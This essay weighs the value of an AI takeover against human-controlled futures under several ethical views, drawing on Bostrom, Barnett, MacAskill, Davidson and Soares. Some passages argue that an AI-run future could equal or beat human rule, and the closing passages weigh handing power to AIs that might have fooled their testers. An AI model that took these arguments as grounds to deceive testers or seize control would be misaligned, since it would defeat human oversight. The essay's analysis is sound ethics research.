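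EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss caused by extinction, although he used it for the loss caused by delay. The looser use is misleading when AI causes the extinction, because the AIs might settle the galaxies themselves. On the total view, a takeover is then bad only if AI-run futures are worth less than human-run ones, and Barnett doubts that they are. If an AI-run future were worth 90% as much as a human-run one, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one million years, compared with ten million if the AI-run future were worth nothing. If the two futures were worth the same, no delay would be worthwhile. If the AI-run future were worth more, the total view would favour a takeover, even one that killed everyone.

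A million years is still far longer than any delay under discussion. Someone who holds the total view and expects AIs to do even slightly worse than people therefore has a strong reason to put safety first. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to this way of thinking, which treats AI differently from housing policy, medicine and even war.

The main difficulty with the total view is that people alive today hardly count under it. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians using this to guide policy. The total view also implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller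 one whose members all flourish, an implication the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion".

### The person-affecting view

Many people think morality is about helping somebody. A person who never exists can't miss anything, so failing to create her wrongs nobody. This is the best argument for the person-affecting view, and it fits how most of us treat our friends and neighbours.

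The view faces a problem because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose we adopt an energy policy that makes the twenty-third century miserable. The policy also changes which couples meet and which children they have, so the people living then would never have existed without it. They can't say that we made them worse off, yet most people think the policy would be wrong. Parfit called this the "non-identity problem".

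In 2003, Bostrom thought that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his argument for safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out in detail what such a view implies about AI, and delay looks much worse than it did in his earlier argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

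#### The simplest condition

Suppose people must launch a superintelligence now or never build one. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, and L₁ the average if the launch succeeds. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which means x < 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. For L₁, he assumes that better medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy young adults in rich countries. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). The limit on x is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

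The prospect of a very long life accounts for most of this. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be 67%.

Bostrom told a critic that the calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. The calculation leaves out who gains and who loses, how reluctant people are to gamble with their lives, and the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable, but the paper's tables of these limits have the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", which invites that misreading.

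The 97% limit also applies to the chance of extinction, not of takeover. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100%, since some people might survive. If a takeover killed half of humanity and the AI gave everyone else 1,400 good years, the average would be 700 years, so launching the AI would raise life expectancy even if a takeover were certain. This example assumes that an AI with unintended goals would share its medicine with the survivors.

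Some survivors might also be worse off than the dead. Several readers objected that Bostrom's models treat death as the worst possible result. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch are good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to about 49%.

#### When waiting makes AI safer

Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. Meanwhile people keep dying at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. It is worth waiting as long as the extra safety gained in a year outweighs the deaths during it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

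P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For a yearly reduction of g, r is −ln(1 − g). The table applies this formula to several illustrative cases.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
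|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

The longest delays make sense when progress on safety is slow but still useful. A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, but if it hardly improves, people die during the wait and the survivors gain little.

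Changing other assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay is 9 years. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises that to about 15 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, waiting becomes less attractive, and the best delay falls to about 6 years.

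People may also care less about extra years if they already expect to live a long time. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In Bostrom's middle setting for this effect, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Adding this effect to the same case brings the delay back to about 9 years.

Safety research might speed up once researchers can study a finished system, so Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months or years. Sometimes it is also best to hurry through the earlier period to reach the time when safety improves fastest.

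If developers can test the system, they should decide when to launch as results come in, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The tests in Bostrom's model can expose a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

His advice to hurry assumes that someone can enforce the pause. If competition forced developers to deploy AGI as soon as they built it, hurrying would shorten the time for safety work without gaining the productive period at the end.

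#### Who gains from an earlier launch

The best launch date also varies from person to person. With a risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the formula implies that someone with an average of 8 years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years.

Many ethicists give more weight to benefits that go to people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often can't wait as long.

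It could favour a later one if about seventy years makes a full life and further years add little. Young people would then be the worse off, because they have not yet had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because they often bring illness and loneliness, and better medicine could change that. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

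#### Objections to the model

Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. The paper reads like a case for haste, but if anyone calls it reckless, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one ethical view. Other readers made the same complaint, pointing out that he presents the comparison with surgery as simply the right one, without saying that it depends on a person-affecting view.

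Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth. It may be one part of a more complex view, and philosophers often study such parts separately. He admitted that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications.

Häggström also objects that the model counts years of good life but ignores most of what people want. Parents want their children to grow up, and many people want humanity to continue. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

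Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier launch for hers. This reply is reasonable for people who are already alive, but it does not cover concern for people who don't exist yet, because they have no current wishes that could cancel it.

Even a modest concern for later generations more than doubles the acceptable delay in the 50% case. One reader changed the model so that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who might live after them. Without this concern, the best delay is 9 years, the risk at launch is 32%, and life expectancy is 774 years. If people accept a life expectancy of about 697 years, they can wait nearly 22 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 16%.

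Another reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan that certainly kills 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the rest very long lives. Everyone's life expectancy is the same, so the two are equal in the simplest model. Most people would call the plan an atrocity, but it would at least leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. He added that the plan makes people's lives very unequal, which matters to some egalitarians.

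Critics also doubted that superintelligence is the only route to a long life. Bostrom does consider what would happen if medicine slowed ageing by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting fifty years for AGI would then be about as deadly as waiting less than ten years is now, so people could accept a much longer delay. His critics wanted him to estimate how likely this was and include it in the main calculation. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would favour waiting longer. But longevity research has been slow, and very few people have their bodies frozen.

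### The species-preserving view

In his 2024 essay, Barnett compared three moral perspectives and reached a different verdict on AI policy for each.

| Perspective | Work on aligning AI | Delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly about neutral |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
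| Benefiting people alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three |

He finds the species-preserving view the least convincing. In his example, a cure for ageing is delayed by a hundred years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At today's death rate, about 6.2 billion people would die during the delay, although the cure would not have saved all of them. With eight billion people alive, the lower risk saves 80 million lives on average. Someone who cared only about existing people would therefore reject the delay, although someone who cared mainly about the survival of humankind could accept it.

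Barnett calls the view speciesist because it gives special importance to membership of a species. The view rules out, even in principle, that an AI civilisation could be just as valuable. He suggests that people who hold it reflect on why they want to preserve an abstract category such as a species, rather than living individuals or things like happiness.

A defender can reply that special concern for one's own group doesn't imply that other groups have less value. Parents put their children first without believing those children matter more than anyone else's. Bernard Williams defends human loyalty in a similar way. Someone could accept that an AI civilisation would be as good as ours and still have a reason to save ours.

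Others may care about humanity because of what people have made and what they have left unfinished. Scientists, musicians and campaigners usually expect somebody to carry on their work. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that many of our projects would lose their point if we knew that humanity would soon end, even if we lived out our normal lives. One critic of Bostrom similarly imagined that everyone alive became infertile but was otherwise happy. The critic expected almost any politician to regard this as a catastrophe, a reaction that is hard to explain if only existing people's welfare matters.

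It is less clear how much ordinary people care about the distant future. Another participant in that discussion cited research by Schubert and colleagues, whose respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way. Falling birth rates are not clear evidence of indifference, because people can choose to have few children and still want humanity to continue.

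It is hard to specify what must survive under the species-preserving view. A few thousand people in a reserve would preserve *Homo sapiens*. So would a new population that AIs grew from genetic records after everyone now alive had died. Neither would satisfy someone who cared about our culture and plans. But if culture is what matters, AIs that continued our music and science might preserve part of it without any humans. The view may therefore rule out extinction but still allow many futures in which people have lost nearly everything they cared about.

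### Suffering-focused views

Suffering-focused views start from the idea that one person's happiness doesn't make up for another's agony. Few people would torture a child to give a million strangers a slightly better holiday. Moderate versions count suffering several times as much as happiness, while strict versions hold that no amount of happiness can compensate for the worst suffering.

The weight given to suffering relative to happiness can reverse the comparison between human and AI futures. Suppose a human future contains happiness worth 0.5 and suffering worth 0.03, while an AI future contains happiness worth 0.05 and suffering worth 0.005. With equal weights, the human future is worth 0.47 and the AI future 0.045. If suffering counts 20 times as much as happiness, the human future is worth −0.1 and the AI future −0.05. The AI future is then better because it has fewer minds that can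 suffer. The two are equally bad when suffering counts 18 times as much.

The main difficulty with strong suffering-focused views is that they can rank an empty universe above one in which nearly everyone is happy, and a painless end to all life above its continuation. Someone who finds that unacceptable can give suffering less weight, but there is no agreed way to choose how much. Suffering-focused views don't automatically favour AI control. If AI workers suffered as much as some writers fear, AI control could be the worst outcome on any of these views.

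### Views with an upper limit on value

Some people think that once the universe contains enough good lives, adding more makes less and less difference. One simple way to express this is

V = N ÷ (N + K)

where N is the number of good lives and K is the number at which the universe has half its maximum value. If K is a trillion, ten trillion good lives have a value of 0.91, and 10³⁰ good lives have a value of almost exactly 1. Someone with this view would choose a guarantee of ten trillion good lives over a 50% chance of 10³⁰ and a 50% chance of none. Someone with the total view would gamble.

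An upper limit on value prevents tiny chances of enormous populations from dominating every decision. It also makes human lives on and near Earth matter more, since people would not need distant galaxies to achieve most of the possible value. A future in which AIs took the galaxies but let people flourish around the Sun might score close to 1, provided the AIs did not fill those galaxies with suffering.

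The limit itself is hard to justify. When N is already large, giving another billion people good lives instead of miserable ones would barely change V, even though it would matter to them just as much as if N were small. The value of our future could also depend on how many good lives distant aliens had already lived, which seems irrelevant to what we should do here.

Limits can also apply to the value of one person's wealth. Barnett's one-in-three figure draws on a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which people may accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for much higher consumption. That result assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. When Jones instead caps the total benefit a person can get from consumption, people accept much less risk. They accept large risks again if AI also makes them live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly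 than extra consumption.

### Rights and consent

On all these views, an action's merit depends on its expected results. On a rights-based view, a launch can be wrong even if the results are good, because the developers would be risking the lives of people who had not consented. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without permission wrongs him, even if the operation improves his chances. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent.

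Häggström thinks that respecting people's preferences requires their informed consent. Requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse, so he asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the options. Bostrom also expects that the actual decision process will not be fully legitimate, so he asks how people might nudge it in a better direction.

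A rule against imposing any risk on people without their consent would forbid most of ordinary life. Every driver, for example, slightly endangers pedestrians. We accept this partly because the risk is small, the law limits it, and most pedestrians also benefit from roads. The chance of extinction that many AI researchers give is far larger, and nobody can opt out. But a rights-based view still needs a way to separate permissible risks from forbidden ones, and that may require weighing harms against benefits, which the view was meant to avoid.

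Majority consent has problems of its own. If 60% of people voted to launch, the other 40% would face the risk against their will, while a 60% vote to wait might cost people with fatal illnesses their only chance of a cure. Supporters of the rights-based view can answer that no one inflicts old age on anyone, whereas developers would be responsible for a launch that killed people. This will not persuade anyone who sees little moral difference between killing people and letting them die.

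### Acting under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain that one of these views is correct. One response, developed by MacAskill and others, is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The analyst multiplies each option's value under each view by the probability that the view is right, then adds the results.

Suppose someone gives the total view a 1% chance of being right and the person-affecting view 99%, and is considering a policy that delays AI by ten years and lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. At current rates, about 620 million people would die during the delay. If AI would have saved all of them, the policy loses a net 540 million or so present lives, because the lower extinction risk saves 80 million on average. On the total view, with 10³⁰ possible future lives and nothing of value after extinction, the policy gains 10²⁸ lives. Weighting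 that gain by 1% still leaves 10²⁶ lives, so the total view determines the result, and it would even if its chance of being right were one in a billion billion.

Suffering-focused views can have equally enormous stakes. If someone adds up the raw numbers, a choice affecting everyone alive might therefore depend on which of two very improbable views is slightly more probable. The calculation also assumes that a life matters equally on both views, although there may be no common unit for comparing the two views.

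Rescaling avoids this by scoring the best available option on each view 1 and the worst 0. The example below uses invented scores and gives the person-affecting view a 60% chance of being right and the total view a 40% chance.

| Option | Person-affecting view | Total view | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Wait fifty years | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Develop AI quickly, then pause for two years | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 |

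The compromise ranks highest because it is fairly good on both views. But rescaling also removes information about how much is at stake, because the gap between the best and worst options is always 1, whether a choice affects a trillion galaxies or one village.

A third approach, which Bostrom developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its chance of being right. The delegates bargain before they vote. To prevent a majority from ignoring everyone else, they act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the example, without a deal, 60 delegates who favoured an immediate launch would expect a score of 0.6 and the other 40 would expect 0.4. The compromise gives them 0.8 and 0.7, so both groups prefer it.

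Astronomical stakes still matter in such a parliament, but they don't give the total view control of everything. The total view's delegates would care so much about extinction that they might give up their votes on health, poverty and education in return for support on that issue. Within AI policy, person-affecting delegates have little use for distant galaxies, so they could leave those to the total view in return for quicker access to new medicines.

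Such deals are harder to make with delegates who think it is always wrong to endanger people without their consent, because they may refuse any trade that allows it. Bargaining also depends on which options are available. If the only choices were to launch at once or wait fifty years, and the delegates had no other issues to trade, the 60 would outvote the 40.

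## Comparing an unaligned future with the alternatives

Whichever ethical view an analyst adopts, knowing that an unaligned future would be bad does not settle how much it is worth to prevent one. That also depends on what would happen instead. Suppose some measure lowers the probability of an unaligned future from p₀ to p₁. The gap F − U measures the benefit of each point of reduction only if human control is what replaces the unaligned future. More generally, let R be the value of the reference alternative, whatever that turns out to be. Then

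value of prevention = (p₀ − p₁) × (R − U)

An error of 0.1 in R distorts the result as much as an error of 0.1 in U, so we should estimate both with equal care, but people often don't. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a view, common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that outcomes are effectively all or nothing and depend on alignment alone. People who hold this view can set R at 1 and U at 0 without estimating either.

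R is usually an average, because a world without an AI takeover can still have several outcomes. Suppose such a world has a 70% chance of broad human control worth 0.3, a 20% chance of a dictatorship worth 0.05, and a 10% chance of a collapse that leaves space empty, worth 0. R is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.22, rather than the 0.3 of the most likely case.

### Ideal people and realistic machines

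We can easily end up comparing the AIs that companies will probably build with an idealized humanity. In such a comparison, we assume that the AIs have whatever odd goals their training happened to produce, but that humans have somehow agreed on what is good and devoted the resources of the galaxies to it.

The estimated value of preventing an AI takeover can depend heavily on the human future it is compared with. Suppose an AI future is worth 0.05. Lowering the chance of takeover by ten percentage points gains 0.095 in expected value if the alternative is an ideal human future worth 1, but only 0.005, or one-nineteenth as much, if the alternative is a human future worth 0.1.

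The opposite mistake is to compare people as they are, with their wars and factory farms, to an AI civilisation whose members are all conscious and content. In a fair comparison, we ask of both sides how much of their resources those in power would use to do good, how sound their idea of good would be, and how they would treat whoever worked for them.

### Survival without a near-best future

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that avoiding catastrophe would not bring a near-best future by default. He uses a model that Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out in more detail. In this model, S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. F is a share of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

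MacAskill puts S above 80% and F below 10%, and works through the case where S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Removing every threat to survival would raise S from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise F from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would gain as much as guaranteeing survival, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1.

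The ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) ÷ ((1 − S)F). The table shows this ratio for the three pairs of values that MacAskill considers.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

These ratios compare complete solutions to two problems, and nobody has a complete solution to either. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may not be able to do much to raise F. He therefore claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival have roughly similar priority.

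The calculation also assigns a takeover a value of zero, which becomes a worse approximation as F falls. An AI future worth 0.05 is a near-total loss compared with the best feasible future, but it is half as good as a human future worth 0.1. If every failure to survive were a takeover with that value, preventing them all would gain 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.01, half of MacAskill's figure. If each takeover were worth −0.1, preventing them all would gain 0.04, twice MacAskill's figure. Estimating U therefore matters more for someone who expects human futures to be mostly disappointing.

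#### Why people might miss the target

One ethical mistake by the people in charge can make a future far less valuable than it could have been. The pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives an example in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that contrasts the total view with a "critical level" view, on which a happy life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold.

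Suppose the most efficient way to maximise total welfare is to create enormous numbers of lives barely worth living. A future designed to suit the critical level view might then have only about 1% of the possible value according to the total view, while a future designed to suit the total view could have negative value according to the critical level view. Philosophers who specialise in the problem still disagree about which view is right.

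A narrow target is not impossible to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses this comparison to reject the inference that the expected value of the future must be barely above zero. People could reach a mostly great future if most of them came to hold accurate moral views and acted on them. They could also reach one if only some people did and then traded with everyone else, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is the likelier route. They still consider a near-best future very unlikely unless people try hard to bring it about, as MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

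AIs could in principle take the same routes. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that a society run by AI systems might reach a near-best future if the systems converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* challenges the assumption that people would arrive at correct moral views through reflection, and says that it needs defending. It adds that human futures worse than nothing are easy to imagine, so giving humanity more power could do harm.

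#### The worlds that need rescuing

MacAskill adds a point from the economist Philip Trammell that lowers R further. A world that comes close to catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or badly led, so its future will probably be less valuable if it survives.

Suppose half of all possible worlds are careful, with a 5% risk of takeover and a human future worth 0.5. The other half are careless, with a 35% risk and a human future worth 0.1. The average world that avoids takeover is worth about 0.34. But if some measure halves the risk everywhere, seven eighths of the takeovers it prevents would have happened in careless worlds, so R, the average value of the human futures it saves, is only 0.15. If U, the value of an unaligned future, is 0.05, then preventing a takeover is worth 0.10, about a third of the 0.29 we would get by using the average surviving world instead of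 R.

The correction would be smaller if takeovers happened mainly because alignment is technically difficult. Even well-run worlds would then face a high risk of takeover, and preventing a takeover in one of them would preserve a better future.

### What people would ask aligned AI to do

Barnett predicts that people would use aligned AI mostly for their own consumption, based on how they spend money now. He notes that gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of the median American household's spending in 2019. If that share stayed the same and everything else people did was worth nothing on the value scale, F would be at most about 0.03, which it would reach only if every gift did as much good as possible.

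The 3.1% figure leaves out taxes, some of which pay for strangers' health care and pensions, and Barnett does not offer it as a full measure of altruism. His critics can also question whether the share would stay the same. In the discussion of Soares and Bensinger's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), one participant predicted that the universe's resources would satisfy their own selfish desires almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds.

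The two predictions differ more as wealth grows. Suppose a woman has 100 units of wealth, gives away 3, and would never want more than 10,000 for herself. If aligned AI gave her a billion units, she would have 99.999% of it left for other purposes. If she kept giving away 3%, she would give away 30 million units and keep the rest.

Barnett replies that people today are far richer than their ancestors but do not obviously give away a larger share of their income. This is evidence that people's wants grow with their income, but it covers only a narrow range of wealth. Their wants might stop growing long before they were rich enough to own a galaxy.

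Even with resources left over, people would have to use them well. Barnett doubts that long reflection would ensure this, because he thinks writers often exaggerate how much moral reasoning has shaped history and that mundane economic forces have mattered more. He also thinks it plausible that AIs able to suffer would be more productive or more efficient to train. People who put their own consumption first might then accept the suffering, as most of them do with farm animals.

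### How people would treat aligned AIs

AIs could also suffer because of efforts to make them safe for humans. Bradley and Saad imagine a company in 2080 that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is at first an incoherent mixture of theirs, and it becomes fully coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of biological processing. For part of that time, her experience may resemble dreaming or psychosis. The company's techniques for making her safe include confining her, monitoring her and changing her goals.

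Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if, given the evidence, it has a non-negligible chance of being a moral patient, so they do not need to prove that Emma is conscious. They make the same argument about near-term descendants of today's language models. A company that has developed such a system can run copies cheaply, so it could repeat any mistreatment on an enormous scale.

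How much this lowers R depends on whether the mistreatment ends. A decade of harsh testing would barely change the score of a future lasting billions of years, although it would still wrong the AIs. Permanent mistreatment could lower the score a great deal. Suppose a human future spends half its resources on running AI workers and is worth 0.3 if they are content. Their lives are worth 0.1 per unit of resources if they are content and −0.1 if they are miserable, so making them miserable reduces the future's value to 0.2. If an unaligned future is worth 0.1, the advantage of human control falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

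Bradley and Saad want developers to delay systems that merit moral consideration until the ethical problems are resolved. They don't conclude that anyone should build unaligned AIs instead of aligned ones, or claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely.

### Rule by one person or a small group

An obedient AI could serve a tyrant. Davidson argues that if one person or a small group used AI to take over the world, the result might be worse than a takeover by the AIs themselves.

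He compares people who would seize power with AIs that would seize power, since neither group is typical. The people would be more likely than average to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Some might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with alien goals would have no such desires, and its developers would try not to encourage them. This difference could outweigh many others, because deliberate cruelty by someone who controls the galaxies is one of the few ways a future could have a value far below zero.

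Human rulers might also make terrible mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from a rival civilisation or committing themselves to something ruinous. Davidson thinks an AI would avoid such errors because it would have to be extremely intelligent to take over, and he calls this a very big deal. But he also points out that a ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well.

On the other hand, the goals of an AI that had escaped control could be stranger than any person's. Most people, including many bad ones, enjoy friendship, love and games, so a dictator's future would probably contain some of these. A ruler who had been ruthless to gain power might also behave better once secure and surrounded by abundance.

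Davidson says he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, but he is less confident than usual in his methods and conclusions.

Rule by one person also blocks the route to a good future that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider most likely. Under a dictator, people with good values would have nothing to trade, so the future would depend on what one person wanted.

The comparison affects the choice of safety measures. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of AI takeover by five percentage points but, by making AIs more obedient, raises the chance of human dictatorship by three. Broad human control becomes only two points more likely. If broad control is worth 0.3, dictatorship 0.05 and AI takeover 0.1, the measure gains

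0.02 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025

Assuming that every averted takeover led to broad control would put the estimated gain at 0.05 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.01, which is four times too high. If dictatorship were worth −0.1, the measure would do more harm than good.

MacAskill suggests giving AIs good, reflective values as well as making them accept correction. An AI with such values might refuse to help a would-be dictator. If it took over anyway, it might also build a better future than an AI that had only learned to obey. Giving AIs these values could therefore raise U as well as R.

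### People without superintelligence

Soares and Bensinger compare misaligned AI with three other futures, using the seven bins that run from strong utopia to strong dystopia. Soares gave odds for each bin, which the table shows as rounded percentages. The table also includes his forecast for people who never build superintelligence and never lose their part of the universe to aliens. He calls the numbers very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff.

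| Scenario | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Conscious meh | Unconscious meh | Weak dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with aligned superintelligence | About 100% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |
| People who never build superintelligence | 3% | 15% | 21% | 15% | 42% | 3% |
| The same, if aliens never overpower them | 14% | 68% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
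| A random alien species with aligned superintelligence | 1% | 1% | 43% | 22% | 27% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | 10% | 90% | Under 0.5% |

Soares gives strong dystopia a less than 0.5% chance in every scenario. He ranks aligned superintelligence first, then people without superintelligence, then the aliens, and misaligned AI last. He has a vague intuition that value drops by a large factor at each step.

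In the first row, Soares assumes that people have solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, so a near-certain utopia follows almost by definition. Using that row as R would repeat the mistake of comparing realistic AIs with perfect people. None of the scenarios covers the future Barnett expects, in which AIs do what people ask and people ask mainly for ordinary things.

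The second row is pessimistic because of the threat from aliens. Soares thinks that people without superintelligence would have a 50% chance of being overpowered by an evolved alien species, a 30% chance of losing to a misaligned AI that aliens had built, and only a 20% chance of keeping their part of the universe. If they kept it, he is fairly hopeful, provided that groups remain free to leave decaying communities and found new ones. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that society gets stuck in a bad state, such as a permanent tyranny, and never makes much use of the stars.

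He does not expect people to abstain forever, and he supports delaying superintelligence until they can align it. A successful pause leads to aligned AI later, and whatever living people lose by waiting should be subtracted from its value. The second row is therefore the wrong alternative for judging a pause.

The percentages do not determine an expected value, because each bin covers a range of values. Suppose, for example, that strong utopia is worth 1, weak utopia 0.3, "pretty good" 0.01, both kinds of "meh" 0, and weak dystopia −0.05. The future of people who never build superintelligence and never meet hostile aliens is then worth about 0.34. The aliens' future is worth about 0.016 and the misaligned AI's about 0, which agrees with Soares's ranking. If weak dystopia is worth −0.5 instead, the aliens' future falls to about −0.009, below the AI's. But Soares expects a random alien species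 to do much better than an empty universe, since he thinks cruel, conscious aliens are fairly rare.

### Leaving the galaxies to aliens

Soares infers from how early we appeared that aliens probably exist. If intelligent life hardly ever evolves, a species like ours could appear at any time when conditions suit it. If it evolves easily, expanding civilisations will eventually take most of the resources and prevent later species from arising. Any species that does arise would then appear early in the universe's history, as we apparently did. Soares considers this weak to moderate evidence. He expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so what happens to the stars within roughly 250 million light-years of Earth depends on what people build.

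Aliens hardly affect the choice between human control and unaligned AI if both civilisations would expand equally far, because each would keep aliens out of the same region. They matter much more when the alternative is that nobody from Earth expands. Suppose aliens would eventually settle 40% of the region we could have reached, and would achieve a fifth of the possible value of that part. Leaving the region to them would then be worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of its possible value. An unaligned future worth 0.05 on the same scale would be better than an empty universe, but worse than an asteroid killing everyone on Earth and leaving the region to the aliens.

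A human future worth 0.3 is better than either, so this does not make extinction attractive. Soares rejects destroying ourselves in the hope that aliens will do well, and he is very unsure whether most of them would be conscious. He thinks there is about a one in four chance that his current models contain a huge mistake. If they don't, he gives odds of only one to two, or one to three, that many advanced species are conscious.

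### Handing over power on purpose

Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, used a personal guest post in its newsletter to argue for deliberately giving power to AIs that pursue what is good. Since people would have chosen these successors, such a future counts as human control, and its value belongs in R. The argument does not support a takeover by AIs that nobody chose.

The argument is that AIs could make better decisions than people. Like Davidson, Bentham's Bulldog thinks training can make AIs kinder than evolution made us. Superintelligent AIs would also be better at judging difficult plans, such as those for dividing up space without wasting most of it in competition. They could respond to some dangers faster than any human government.

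Bentham's Bulldog sorts possible futures into three kinds. In an optimal world, those in charge follow the correct moral values. A compromise world is good according to many reasonable moral views. An unguided world, which resembles ours, isn't organised around any such view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world. If there are moral truths, a well-executed handover would probably produce an optimal world, while continued human rule would produce an unguided one worth less than 1% as much. If there are no moral truths, the handover would probably produce a compromise world.

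Whether to hand over control depends mostly on these guesses. Suppose a handover is worth 0.5 if the AIs are as good as they seem and 0.05 if they have fooled their testers. If human rule is worth less than 0.01, handing over is better even if the AIs have certainly fooled their testers. If human rule is worth 0.3, people should hand over only if they are more than about 56% confident that the AIs are as good as they seem.

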